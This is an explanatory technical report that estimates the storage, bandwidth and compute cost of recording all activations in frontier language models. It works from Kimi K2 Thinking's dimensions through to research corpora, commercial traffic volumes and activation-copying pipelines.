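# The storage and compute cost of observing every activation in frontier AI models

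## What is an activation, and why can every one be observed in principle?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes which text is likely to follow. It does this with a neural network, which is a long series of multiplications, additions and a few other simple operations on lists of numbers. Some of those numbers are weights, which developers set by training the network and then save in a file. After that, the weights stay the same whatever anyone types. The rest are activations, which the network computes as it processes a particular input. The computer normally overwrites them within a fraction of a second.

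A model's file contains all its weights, but activations have no final total because the model produces a new set for every word it processes. Activations are also more directly related to any single answer, because they are the steps the network computed to reach it, while the weights determine what it would compute for any possible question.

Frontier developers, the companies that build the strongest models, mostly keep their network designs secret. But the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its trillion-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025, so it can serve as a worked example. The dimensions below come from NVIDIA's *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking*, a reference page for developers.

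### The path of one token

Kimi K2 Thinking is a transformer, like nearly all large language models. The program first splits the text into tokens, each usually a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary of about 160,000. The example here follows the last token, "is", in the text "The capital of France is", assuming that each word is one token.

The network starts by copying the row for "is" from the embedding, a table in the weights that holds a row of 7,168 numbers for every token in the vocabulary. This vector (the list of numbers) would be the same in any other sentence containing "is", so it contains no information about France yet. The token's vector stays 7,168 numbers long all the way through the network, and this length is called the model's width.

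The vector then goes through 61 layers, each with an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. Each block computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is just the embedding plus everything the blocks have added so far.

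Attention is where information passes from one token to another. Each layer of Kimi K2 Thinking has 64 attention heads, which work in parallel. A head multiplies every token's vector by some of its weights to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of "is" with the key of each token up to and including "is" itself, which gives one score per token, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive fractions that add up to one. If A_ij is the fraction that token *i* assigns to token *j*, and v_j is the value vector of token *j*, the head's result for token *i* is

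r_i = Σ_{j ≤ i} A_ij v_j

A last multiplication brings this result back to 7,168 numbers, and the block adds it to the residual stream. If the fraction for "France" was large, the vector for "is" now carries something about France. (Kimi K2 Thinking uses a variant that compresses keys and values first. That adds a few intermediate numbers and leaves the principle alone.)

The feed-forward block handles each token separately. In the plain version, it multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a non-linear function to each, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return to the original width. Researchers call the entries of the longer list neurons. Kimi K2 Thinking uses this plain version in only one layer. The other 60 layers each contain 384 small feed-forward networks, called experts, with 2,048 neurons each. A router selects eight of them for each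 token, and one additional expert runs for every token, so only about 32 billion of the model's trillion weights are used for any given token. The other 376 experts in each layer compute nothing for that token, so they have no activations to record.

After the last layer the residual stream is

h_61 = h_0 + Σ_{ℓ = 1…61} (a_ℓ + f_ℓ)

where h_0 is the embedding and a_ℓ and f_ℓ are what the attention and feed-forward blocks of layer ℓ added. That makes a sum of 123 vectors. To get a prediction, the network multiplies the final vector of the last token by one more matrix, a step that *Failure by Interference* (2025) writes out as a single equation. The outcome is a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the program either takes the most probable token, here presumably "Paris", or draws one at random according to the probabilities.

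Every number in this account that is not a weight is an activation, including the queries, the attention fractions, the neurons and the logits. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the residual stream is the only channel through which the parts of a standard transformer communicate across layers and positions. Someone who has the weights and every token's residual stream after layer 20 can therefore compute everything from layer 21 onwards. Most activations, however, are inside the blocks. Elhage and colleagues note that a single feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

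A.X K2, a model with 688 billion weights, has the same number of layers (61) and the same width (7,168) as the example, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 differs more from the standard design. It has 93 layers, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) notes that some of them can take input directly from the residual stream of earlier layers. In such a model, the residual stream after one layer is no longer enough to compute the later layers.

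### Prefill, decode and the size of a number

A forward pass is one run of the network over its input. A chatbot first processes the prompt in a stage called prefill, which handles many tokens at once because they are all already available. It then generates the answer one token at a time, with a new forward pass for each, in a stage called decode. A head uses only the current token and earlier ones, so the prompt's activations do not change as the answer grows. The program therefore keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory (the KV cache) and computes only the new token's activations at each step. By then, the other activations of the earlier tokens are gone unless someone copied them.

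The hardware does quite different work in prefill and decode. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes prefill as one large matrix multiplication, with one row for each token in all the prompts. In decode, the number of rows shrinks to the number of conversations the machine is serving at that moment. The model therefore produces many activations at once while it processes a prompt, and far fewer at each step while it writes.

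Each activation takes up a fixed number of bytes, set by its numerical precision. In the 32-bit format FP32, a value takes 4 bytes and keeps about seven significant digits. The 16-bit format BF16 takes 2 bytes and keeps two or three digits over the same range. Eight-bit formats take 1 byte and can represent at most 256 distinct values. One residual stream vector of Kimi K2 Thinking, for one token after one layer, takes 28,672 bytes in FP32, 14,336 in BF16 and 7,168 in an 8-bit format.

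For a model that runs in BF16, a 2-byte copy of an activation is usually exact. Cankaya describes how the chip adds up the products of a matrix multiplication in FP32, rounds the total to BF16, and stores the rounded value in memory, where the next stage reads it. The copy is exact because the network itself uses the rounded value. Compressing it to 1 byte would lose information.

### Why every value is within reach

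An activation is a pattern of bits in the memory of a chip, usually a graphics processor (GPU), that the model's operator owns or rents. Software can copy these bits any number of times. Copying takes time but doesn't change the original, so the next layer receives the same numbers it would have received anyway. Researchers copy the values directly, without a measuring instrument, so there is no measurement error. In practice, they attach a hook, a short piece of code that runs whenever a chosen part of the network finishes and saves that part's output.

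Hooks do not catch quite everything, because much GPU code saves time by merging several steps into one and keeping the intermediate values in the processor's registers. The values that never reach main memory include the FP32 totals and the partial sums in FlashAttention, a widely used fast implementation of attention. An operator who wants them can run slower code that writes them out, or recompute them elsewhere. Cankaya wrote an emulator that recomputes them on an ordinary processor and matches the intermediate results of several NVIDIA GPUs bit for bit, including the FP32 totals. Most of the tests covered single blocks of Qwen 3 4B, a model about 250 times smaller than Kimi K2 Thinking, but one covered a full forward pass through all 36 layers of Qwen 3 4B.

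Recomputing a value is useful only if the result is the same, and for years people who ran language models had the impression that it was not. The same prompt could give slightly different numbers on different runs because computers round after every addition, so (a + b) + c can differ in the last digit from a + (b + c). The order in which GPU software adds numbers depends on the shape of the job, which in turn depends on how many other requests the server is processing in the same batch. This can change the model's output. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports up to 18 different outputs for one prompt in 50 trials with normal settings.

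But this does not come from randomness in the network. Cankaya ran models from several families, including Kimi, on unmodified software and got bit-identical results whenever the GPU model, software versions, number format, batch size, and division of work across GPUs all matched. The contents of the other requests in the batch made no difference. The one real exception was a few routines for compressed weights, in which parallel threads add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Most of these conditions stay fixed while a server runs, but batch size varies, and recording it takes one whole number per forward pass.

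The alternative is to rewrite the GPU code so that batch size doesn't affect the results. LMSYS did this for SGLang, a popular program for serving models, and got one distinct output per prompt instead of 18, with an average slowdown of about 34 percent. However, *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared logits bit by bit and found that the deterministic modes of both SGLang and vLLM, a similar program, still gave mismatches on the small model Gemma 3 4B, for instance between a token's logits from prefill and those from decode. The paper's own system passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven small models, though it is slower than the other two in their normal modes. An operator can therefore repeat a run exactly by keeping good notes or accepting a slower server. Without either, a second run that uses the first run's tokens reproduces the activations only up to small rounding differences.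 If the model generates its answer afresh, a tiny difference can change one token, and everything after it may differ.

Neuroscientists have nothing comparable. Chris Olah, who studies the insides of neural networks and co-founded the AI company Anthropic, listed the advantages of working with artificial networks in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Researchers can record every neuron's response to as many stimuli as they like, without noise or neuron fatigue. They can return to exactly the same neurons later to record something they missed, and colleagues at other institutions can study those neurons too, whereas a neuroscientist who finds an interesting cell in an animal soon loses access to it. The neuroscientist Lindsay (2022) wrote in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that experimenters can observe the activity and connections of all units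 in an artificial network at once, under any condition, which in Lindsay's judgment "far exceeds our experimental abilities for even the simplest of organisms".

Lindsay notes that a researcher who has perfect data and still cannot explain a network can no longer blame an unrecorded region, and has to admit that the recording technology "was never the only bottleneck". Raw activations are hard to interpret. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

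### Reading a value and keeping them all

Researchers record activations mainly to analyse them with tools such as probes and sparse autoencoders. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts one property from an activation vector, for example whether the text so far is in French. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise. Both tools learn from examples, and sparse autoencoders need a great many.

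Olah's essay could treat total recording as routine because its main example was InceptionV1, an image-recognition network whose early stages contain only about 1,000 distinct neurons. A computer can store the responses of a network of that size to millions of pictures in an afternoon. In a language model, a researcher can still pick any single value, such as the 3,000th number in the residual stream after layer 20 at the 500th token, and record it exactly in 2 bytes. Full observability means only that every value can be read this way, not that anyone can store all of them for every token at once. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), a set of sparse autoencoders for two models with about 2 and 9 billion weights, involved saving some 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, which the company compares to a million copies of the English Wikipedia. The autoencoders were built to read the outputs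 of layers and of the blocks within them, but not most of what the two models computed inside those blocks.

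## How large is a complete record, and what would it cost to store?

The 20 pebibytes that Google DeepMind saved for Gemma Scope came from two small models, and only from some of the sites in them. Anyone can estimate the size of such a recording in advance by multiplying five numbers:

bytes = T × L × d × s × b

T is the number of tokens, L the number of layers, d the width of the vector, s the number of sites per layer, and b the number of bytes per value. The result is given in kilobytes (kB), megabytes (MB), gigabytes (GB), terabytes (TB), petabytes (PB), exabytes (EB) or zettabytes (ZB), each a thousand times the previous unit.

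*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) uses the same product to estimate the memory needed by a tool that copies activations while a model generates text. In its worked example, a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192 processes 1,500 tokens, or two to three pages of text, at 2 bytes per value. Copying one site per layer takes 1.97 GB. The tool copies three sites per layer (the output of the attention block, the output of the feed-forward block and the residual stream after both), which takes about 5.9 GB.

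The formula does not include the number of weights. That example uses the dimensions of Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion weights, and recording one site per layer takes 1.31 MB per token. Kimi K2 Thinking has about 14 times as many weights but takes only 0.87 MB, because it has fewer layers and a narrower residual stream. Most of its weights are in the experts, which do not widen the residual stream.

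### What "every activation" can mean

A BF16 copy of the residual stream after each of the 61 layers of Kimi K2 Thinking takes 61 × 14,336 = 874,496 bytes per token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* model card lists the same number of layers and width, so the figures also hold for that later version.

The neurons inside the feed-forward blocks take more space than the residual stream. In each of the 60 layers with experts, the nine experts that run for a token have 18,432 neurons in total. The one plain feed-forward layer also has 18,432, according to a configuration file for the Kimi K2 family on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Replacing the width in the formula with 18,432 gives 61 × 18,432 × 2 bytes, or 2.25 MB per token. That is about 2.6 neurons for every number in the residual stream, slightly below the three to five that *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives as typical for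 feed-forward layers.

The number of attention scores depends on the context length, so the table below includes them for two context lengths. Each row includes everything in the rows above it. The last column is for a corpus of 3 billion tokens, a plausible size for a research project.

| What someone records | Values per token | Size per token | 3 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after one layer | 7,168 | 14 kB | 43 TB |
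| Residual stream after all 61 layers | 437,248 | 0.87 MB | 2.6 PB |
| Plus the neurons that ran | 1,561,600 | 3.1 MB | 9.4 PB |
| Plus attention scores, with 1,000 tokens in view | 5,465,600 | 10.9 MB | 33 PB |
| Plus attention scores, with 100,000 tokens in view instead | 391,961,600 | 784 MB | 2,350 PB |

The record in the bottom row is almost 55,000 times as large as the one in the top row, and people could reasonably call any record but the first "all the activations."

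Even the bottom row of the table omits some activations. The feed-forward networks in Kimi K2 Thinking use a design called SwiGLU, which multiplies the token's vector by two matrices instead of one, applies a non-linear function to one of the resulting lists, and then multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The products are the neurons in the table. Storing the two lists as well would add 4.5 MB per token. Each expert also outputs a vector of 7,168 numbers before the layer adds the nine vectors together, and these take 7.7 MB. The summed outputs of all the attention and feed-forward blocks take 1.7 MB, the logits about 0.3 MB, and the router's scores for the 384 experts in each layer less than 0.05 MB.

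With all of these, the record is about 17 MB per token excluding attention scores, or 20 times the size of the residual stream. It still lacks the queries, keys and values, and some rescaled copies of vectors. Much of the record is redundant. Since the residual stream is a running total of the block outputs, the third site that Desai and colleagues copy adds no information beyond rounding.

### Attention scores grow with the text

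Attention scores are the only part of the record whose size per token grows with the length of the context, because each score belongs to a pair of tokens. Kimi K2 Thinking has 64 heads in each of 61 layers, so it computes 3,904 scores for each pair, which take 7,808 bytes at two bytes each. The scores for one new token therefore take 781 MB when the context is 100,000 tokens long, and about 2 GB at the model's limit of 262,144 tokens.

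The scores overtake the residual stream early. If H is the number of heads and n the number of tokens in view, a token has L × H × n scores and L × d residual values. The two are equal when

n = d / H = 7,168 / 64 = 112

After about 112 tokens, or a paragraph of text, each further token has more attention scores than residual stream values, regardless of the number of layers.

The number of attention scores grows with the square of a document's length, because the first token has one score per head, the second has two, and so on. A document of n tokens has L × H × n(n + 1)/2 scores. At 100,000 tokens, the length of a novel or a long session with a coding agent, the scores take up 39 TB, compared with 87 GB for the residual stream at all layers. The last column of the table also depends on how the researcher splits the corpus into documents. An average of 1,000 tokens in view corresponds to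 documents of about 2,000 tokens, and an average of 100,000 to documents of about 200,000.

In practice, no server holds 39 TB of attention scores. Zhu and colleagues note that the memory needed by the original 2017 transformer grew with the square of the number of tokens, while newer memory-efficient attention needs memory only in proportion to the number of tokens. FlashAttention and similar programs achieve this by fusing the whole attention calculation into one routine, or kernel.

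A fused kernel has to get around a difficulty with softmax, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. That seems to require the full list. The kernel instead takes the keys and values in small blocks and keeps three running quantities for each token and head: the largest score so far (m), the sum of the exponentials so far (z), and the total so far of the value vectors, each multiplied by its exponential (o). When a new block arrives with scores x_j and value vectors v_j, the kernel updates them:

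m′ = max(m, largest x_j)

z′ = e^(m − m′) z + Σ_j e^(x_j − m′)

o′ = e^(m − m′) o + Σ_j e^(x_j − m′) v_j

Subtracting the largest score keeps the exponentials from overflowing the number format, and the factor e^(m − m′) corrects the old totals whenever a larger score appears. After the last block, o divided by z equals the head's result r_i, apart from rounding. Each score stays only briefly in the chip's fast internal memory, and the kernel writes only the result to main memory.

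Slower code can write out the attention scores so that a hook can copy them, but this quickly becomes impractical as prompts get longer. For a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the full score matrices for the 64 heads of one layer take 1.28 TB, far more than a GPU's memory. Half of each matrix is empty because tokens do not attend to later ones, but the remaining 640 GB is still too much. It would be more sensible to save the queries and keys and compute individual scores from them when needed.

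### Experts that never ran

Unlike attention scores, which exist briefly, the activations of experts that the router passes over don't exist unless an operator makes those experts run. Running all 384 experts and the shared one in every layer would produce 47 million neuron activations per token, which would take 95 MB to record instead of 2.25 MB. It would also use all of the trillion weights for each token instead of 32 billion, which is about 31 times the computation. The extra 92 MB would describe what the unchosen experts would have computed. This could interest someone studying how the router chooses, but it had no part in producing the answer.

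### How much other models may differ

Any figure for a closed model is a guess, and Moonshot's next model after Kimi K2 Thinking gives some idea of how uncertain that guess is. According to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, the new model has 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active for each token, more than three times as many active weights as in Kimi K2 Thinking. But the width is still 7,168 and the number of layers rose from 61 to 93, so the residual stream at all layers takes 1.33 MB per token, only about 50% more than before.

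The neuron data grew more, to about 10 MB per token, or 4.5 times the figure for Kimi K2 Thinking. Each token runs through 16 selected experts and two shared ones in each of the 92 expert layers, and each expert has 3,072 neurons.

Attention scores, by contrast, take less space: a new token with 100,000 tokens in view has 461 MB of scores, compared with 781 MB in the older model. Only 24 of the 93 layers, with 96 heads each, compare each token with all earlier ones. The other 69 use a method called Kimi Delta Attention, which hfviewer, a site that charts model designs, describes as gated state updates in place of a quadratic attention matrix. These layers keep a running summary of the text and revise it at each token, so they have no pairwise scores. The summary is itself an activation, so a complete record would need a copy of it at every step.

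The size of the record also depends on the number format. Moonshot lists an 8-bit format for Kimi K3's activations, so an exact copy of the vectors that enter its matrix multiplications could take about half the space it would need at 16 bits. The residual stream may well stay in 16 bits.

Layers times width could easily be three times as large for a closed frontier model as for Kimi K2 Thinking, and it could be several times smaller for the small, cheap models that handle much everyday traffic. Every figure scales in proportion to this product, so readers can adjust them for a model with other dimensions.

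### From a research corpus to a month of traffic

For 3 billion tokens, the residual stream at all layers of Kimi K2 Thinking takes 2.6 PB, only about an eighth of what Google DeepMind saved for Gemma Scope. The 2.6 PB would fit on 88 hard drives of 30 TB each, and a single layer would fit on two.

Commercial traffic is far larger. In May, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *I/O 2026* that the company was processing more than 3.2 quadrillion (3.2 × 10^15) tokens a month across its products, up from about 480 trillion a year earlier and 9.7 trillion the year before that. The newest figure, from Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, covers only the interfaces through which developers and companies pay to use Google's models. These processed nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October, up from 19 billion in May. At the October rate, they would process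 about 1.4 quadrillion tokens in a 30-day month, and the equivalent of the whole 3-billion-token research corpus in less than six seconds.

Google may not process the most tokens. ByteDance's Doubao models averaged 180 trillion tokens a day in June, according to 凤凰网科技's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's cloud conference. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) reports that China as a whole used more than 500 trillion a day that month.

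The next table shows how much data these token volumes would produce if every token went through a model with the dimensions of Kimi K2 Thinking and someone saved the residual stream at 2 bytes per value. An exabyte is a thousand petabytes, and a zettabyte is a million petabytes.

| Traffic | Tokens in 30 days | One layer | All 61 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, paid interfaces only (October 2026) | 1.4 quadrillion | 20 EB | 1.2 ZB |
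| Google, all products (May 2026) | 3.2 quadrillion | 46 EB | 2.8 ZB |
| ByteDance's Doubao models (June 2026) | 5.4 quadrillion | 77 EB | 4.7 ZB |
| All of China (June 2026) | 15 quadrillion | 215 EB | 13 ZB |

Google's 2.8 ZB is about 124,000 times the Gemma Scope recording and would fill 93 million 30 TB drives every month. It would be 8.4 ZB if the dimensions were three times larger, or 0.9 ZB if they were three times smaller. Adding the neurons raises 2.8 ZB to 10 ZB, and adding attention scores with an average of only 1,000 tokens in view raises it to 35 ZB.

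A company might want to record only its own staff's use of AI, for instance to watch coding agents that have access to its systems, but this could still produce a lot of data. Pichai said that Google's internal developer tools were processing more than 3 trillion tokens a day in May, a thousand times the research corpus. Recording the residual stream at all layers for those tokens would produce 2.6 EB a day.

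### Tokens that the model has already read

These figures are probably too high because providers also count tokens that the model does not reprocess. An agent works in many short steps, and at each step it resends the whole history of the task to the model. If that history is still in the KV cache, the server computes new activations only for what the agent has added.

The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz estimates that more than 85 percent of agents' tokens are cached prompts of this kind, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. The estimate uses data from OpenRouter, a platform that connects developers with hundreds of models and in which the firm has invested. The magazine also describes a consultancy where rereading earlier conversation made up 96 percent of its own coding agents' input in September.

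How far this applies to Google is unclear. Heffernan's *Industrialising Intelligence* cites a report by the venture firm Menlo Ventures that agents produce 80 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter, but Google's count includes search summaries and many other products with little history to reread. If 85 percent of Google's tokens came from a cache, the remaining 15 percent would need 0.42 ZB a month for the residual stream at all layers. So caching may lower the estimate by a factor of six or seven, but a month of traffic would still take about 19,000 times as much space as Gemma Scope.

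Caching shrinks a record of attention scores less than it shrinks a record of residual stream vectors, because each new token still has a score for every cached token in every head. Agents with long histories therefore produce relatively few new residual stream vectors but very many attention scores for each new token.

The cache, which the server has to keep for a while anyway, records only a small part of the activations. Kimi K2 Thinking compresses each token's keys and values into 512 numbers per layer, plus a smaller set that encodes position. The 512 numbers take 62 kB per token across all layers, about 7 percent of the size of the residual stream.

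### The bill

Cloud providers charge for storage by the month. A company that buys its own disks pays for them once, and then for servers, electricity and replacements. Both prices depend on the kind of storage and the size of the order, and both are currently unstable. Inc. Russia reports that the memory maker Micron expects the shortage of memory and storage drives to get worse in 2027 and 2028, and customers to pay more than in 2026.

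The table below uses $10 per terabyte as a convenient unit, not a market price. Cost is proportional to price, so at $30 per terabyte every amount is three times as high. The amount is due once for owned disks and every month for cloud storage.

| Record (dimensions of Kimi K2 Thinking) | Size | Drives of 30 TB | Cost for each $10 per TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research corpus, one layer | 43 TB | 2 | $430 |
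| Research corpus, all layers | 2,620 TB | 88 | $26,000 |
| Research corpus, all layers and neurons | 9,370 TB | 313 | $94,000 |
| A month of Google's traffic, one layer | 46 million TB | 1.5 million | $460 million |
| A month of Google's traffic, all layers | 2.8 billion TB | 93 million | $28 billion |

These estimates assume a single uncompressed copy at 2 bytes per value, with no allowance for cached tokens. A backup would double the amounts.

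A research group could afford to store the corpus even at several times the unit price, at least if it deletes the data when the project ends, because storage fees accumulate. At $10 per terabyte per month, keeping the residual stream of the corpus for a year costs about $315,000.

Pichai expected Google's capital spending in 2026, which includes its data centres and chips, to be about $190 billion. Storing the activations from all layers for a year of traffic at the May level would take about 34 billion TB. At $5.66 per terabyte, the disks alone would use up the entire $190 billion. If 85 percent of the tokens came from a cache, they would use it up at about $38 per terabyte. Traffic is also growing. It rose almost sevenfold in the year to May, and if that growth continued, storage would have to become almost seven times cheaper every year to keep the bill constant.

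Storage can also be compared with the price of running the model, which does not depend on the size of the company. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists Moonshot's prices for Kimi K3 as $3.00 per million tokens of uncached input and $15.00 per million tokens of output. At 1.33 MB per token, the residual stream at all layers takes 1.33 TB per million tokens. Saving it would therefore cost a customer more than processing the prompt if storage costs more than $2.25 per terabyte, and more than generating the text if storage costs more than $11.25 per terabyte. Moonshot presumably makes a profit on each token, so these thresholds would be lower for the company itself.

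Saving a single layer's activations, by contrast, costs less than processing the prompt. A million tokens take only 14 GB, so the two costs would be equal only if storage cost $209 per terabyte.

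## What happens when activations are copied out of a running model?

Activations start in the memory of the GPU running the model and have to be copied from there to disk. The slowest device on the way can be almost 20,000 times slower than that memory.

### From GPU memory to disk

Kimi K2 Thinking is too large for one GPU. PyTorch's *TorchSpec* gives eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs as the minimum for serving Kimi K2.5, a later model of the same width, so a server with eight H200s is a realistic example.

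An activation leaves the GPU over PCIe, the standard connection between a GPU and the rest of a server. It arrives in host memory, which is the memory of the server's main processor (CPU). From there it goes either to a drive in the same server or through a network adapter to storage that several servers share. The table gives the bandwidth of one link or device of each kind, and how many tokens per second it could carry if it copied Kimi K2 Thinking's residual stream for each token.

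| Link or device | Bandwidth | Tokens/s, one layer | Tokens/s, all 61 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of one H200 | 4,800 GB/s | 335 million | 5.5 million |
| PCIe 5.0, 16 lanes, one direction | 64 GB/s | 4.5 million | 73,000 |
| Host memory of one CPU (eight channels of DDR5-4800) | 307 GB/s | 21 million | 350,000 |
| Network adapter (400 gigabits per second) | 50 GB/s | 3.5 million | 57,000 |
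| Solid-state drive, writing | about 7 GB/s | 490,000 | 8,000 |
| Hard drive, writing | about 0.25 GB/s | 17,000 | 290 |

The first four bandwidths are nominal values from NVIDIA's specifications and the interface standards, and real transfers are somewhat slower. The drive values are typical, since products differ.

The two bottlenecks are PCIe, which is 75 times slower than the GPU's memory, and the drives, which are slower still. An operator can buy more drives, but each GPU has only one PCIe connection. NVIDIA's later B200 widened the gap between memory and PCIe speeds by raising memory bandwidth to about 8 TB per second while keeping PCIe 5.0.

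### Goodfire's overnight run

*Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* (February 2026) describes how Goodfire, a company that builds tools for understanding AI models, recorded activations from Kimi K2 Thinking to train a sparse autoencoder. Goodfire saved the residual stream after one layer for 3 billion tokens, which it says is roughly half of English Wikipedia. It counts each token's vector as one activation, for a total of 3 billion, but the vectors contain about 21.5 trillion individual numbers. These took up 43 TB, which Goodfire compressed to about 33 TB.

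The job would take 347 days at 100 tokens per second, which Goodfire gives as a naive speed. Each of Goodfire's eight-GPU servers (nodes) processed 14,000 tokens per second while recording activations, so ten nodes could finish in six hours. Goodfire estimates that a simpler method on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week, which works out to about 500 tokens per second per node.

Much of the speed came from running prefill without decode, which was possible because Goodfire prepared all the texts in advance, including those written by a model. It ran them through a modified version of the serving program SGLang because ordinary research code doesn't keep eight GPUs busy.

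The copying also has to stay out of the model's way. A CPU normally runs ahead of the GPU and queues up one calculation after another, so that the GPU always has work. If a hook copies a vector to host memory on the spot, the CPU has to wait until the GPU finishes the layer and the data cross PCIe. The GPU then sits idle until the CPU queues something new. Goodfire avoids these waits by splitting the copy into four steps:

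1. The GPU copies the vectors into a staging buffer, a reserved area of its own memory. This is fast because the data don't leave the GPU, and it frees the original memory for the next layers. Goodfire reserves the area in advance, since allocating memory during the run would take time.
2. The program adds a short record to a ring buffer, a queue of fixed size that reuses its slots. The record contains the location of the copied vectors, information about the tokens they belong to, and a signal that shows when the GPU has completed the copy. It is orders of magnitude smaller than the vectors.
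3. A separate thread, which runs alongside the main program, waits for the signal and moves the vectors over PCIe into pinned host memory. The operating system may not move pinned memory around, so the GPU can write into it directly.
4. Another thread sorts the vectors by document, labels them, compresses them and writes them to disk.

The model keeps computing during the last two steps. If the disk falls behind for a moment, the buffers absorb the difference.

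Goodfire does not give the speed of the same server without recording. On OPT-30B, a smaller model with 30 billion weights, *vLLM-Lens*, a tool that adds recording to the serving program vLLM, ran about 20 percent slower than plain vLLM when it saved activations from one layer. It was still 8.1 times as fast as Transformers, the Hugging Face library that many researchers use.

### Matching vectors to tokens

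A vector is of little use to a researcher who doesn't know which token produced it. In simple research code, the token is obvious because the output has one row per document and one column per token. Serving programs lose this order because they rearrange the work to keep the GPUs busy.

With continuous batching, the server joins tokens from unrelated requests into one long list. If it processes three documents of 700, 1,200 and 400 tokens together, the hook receives 2,300 vectors in a row, and the 800th corresponds to the 100th token of the second document. The attention calculation keeps the documents separate, but the saved list has no markers showing where each one begins.

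Chunked prefill splits long documents over several forward passes to limit memory use. If the chunks are 8,192 tokens long, the 500th vector of a document's third chunk is its 16,884th token. Goodfire's writer thread adds up these offsets and attaches a document label and a position to every piece. It also has to track whether the server is in prefill or decode, because some of SGLang's internal fields, including the one for sequence lengths, mean different things in each.

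When a model is split across GPUs with tensor parallelism, each of the eight GPUs holds a slice of every large matrix and computes part of the result, and the GPUs then combine their parts. A hook that fires before the parts are combined records an incomplete vector, and one that fires on every GPU afterwards records eight copies of the same vector. Goodfire recorded the residual stream after the feed-forward block had added its output, by which point the GPUs had combined their parts.

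This shortcut works for the residual stream but not for most other activations. Neurons and attention heads stay divided among the GPUs, so a fuller record requires pieces from all eight. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents DMI-Lib, a recording library that runs a separate copy of its pipeline on each GPU and labels every piece with its place in the split. Researchers can join the pieces later without slowing the model.

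vLLM's built-in recording feature reuses bookkeeping that the server already does for its KV cache. Schmitt-Ulms explains in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* that this works because each residual vector belongs to a token, just as the keys and values in the cache do. The feature adds a dummy model that computes no attention and only stores the vectors in its own KV cache, so vLLM handles memory, batches and chunks as usual. The stored vectors take up GPU memory. Four layers of the small model Qwen3-8B need 268 MB for a text of 8,000 tokens.

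### Could the links carry every layer?

At 14,000 tokens per second, one of Goodfire's nodes produces

14,000 × 14,336 bytes ≈ 0.2 GB per second for one layer, and

14,000 × 874,496 bytes ≈ 12.2 GB per second for all 61.

Every connection between the GPU and storage can carry the activations from one layer, and even a single hard drive could just about keep up. Activations from all 61 layers would use about a fifth of the bandwidth of one PCIe connection and a quarter of the bandwidth of one network adapter, so moving them off the GPU and the server would be fairly easy. Storing them would be harder, because each node would need two fast solid-state drives or about 50 hard drives writing continuously. A node with 30 TB of solid-state storage would fill up in about 41 minutes, and shared storage for ten nodes would have to accept 122 GB per second for six hours.

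Recording more activations brings the flow closer to the limits inside the server. Adding the neurons raises it to 44 GB per second per node, most of what one network adapter can carry. Including attention scores, with an average of 1,000 tokens in view, would raise it to 153 GB per second. The eight PCIe connections could carry that on paper, since their combined bandwidth is 512 GB per second. With 100,000 tokens in view, the flow would be 11 TB per second, more than 20 times that bandwidth. These figures assume that the model keeps its speed, but recording attention scores would slow it down because the server would have to stop using fused attention code, which never writes the scores out.

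Some users never write the activations to disk. In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them, which speeds up generation. Developers train the draft model on the large model's activations. PyTorch trained one for Kimi K2.5 using four vectors per token for 6 billion tokens, which would take up about 344 TB on disk. TorchSpec sends the vectors over the network from the GPUs that run Kimi to the GPUs that train the draft model, and discards them after use. With suitable network hardware, the vectors go straight into the receiving GPU's memory without passing through the CPU.

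The software between the links can also be too slow. LMSYS's *SpecForge v0.3.0* (2026) says a Python queue would soon become a bottleneck for such data, so the system queues only short references and writes the vectors directly to a network store. vLLM's *Multi-node training* lists both this kind of store and files on a shared disk as options.

Yu and colleagues tested what happens when the GPU produces data faster than PCIe can remove it. They used prefill, the phase in which activations appear fastest. With a small set of hooks, the run took 13 to 32 percent longer than without recording. With all 325 hooks, including those for attention scores, which came from slower, unfused code, it took roughly seven to eight times as long. Larger buffers delayed the backlog but did not prevent it. Setting the tool to skip some requests cut the extra time from 692 percent to 56 percent but left the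 record incomplete.

Below that limit, recording can slow a model only slightly. On an H100, DMI-Lib recorded seven sites in every layer of models with 4 to 14 billion weights and added 0.4 to 6.8 percent to the running time. PyTorch hooks, which researchers commonly use, added 34 to 60 percent. In a separate test of DMI-Lib with fewer sites, writing to a database on disk added about another 5 percent.

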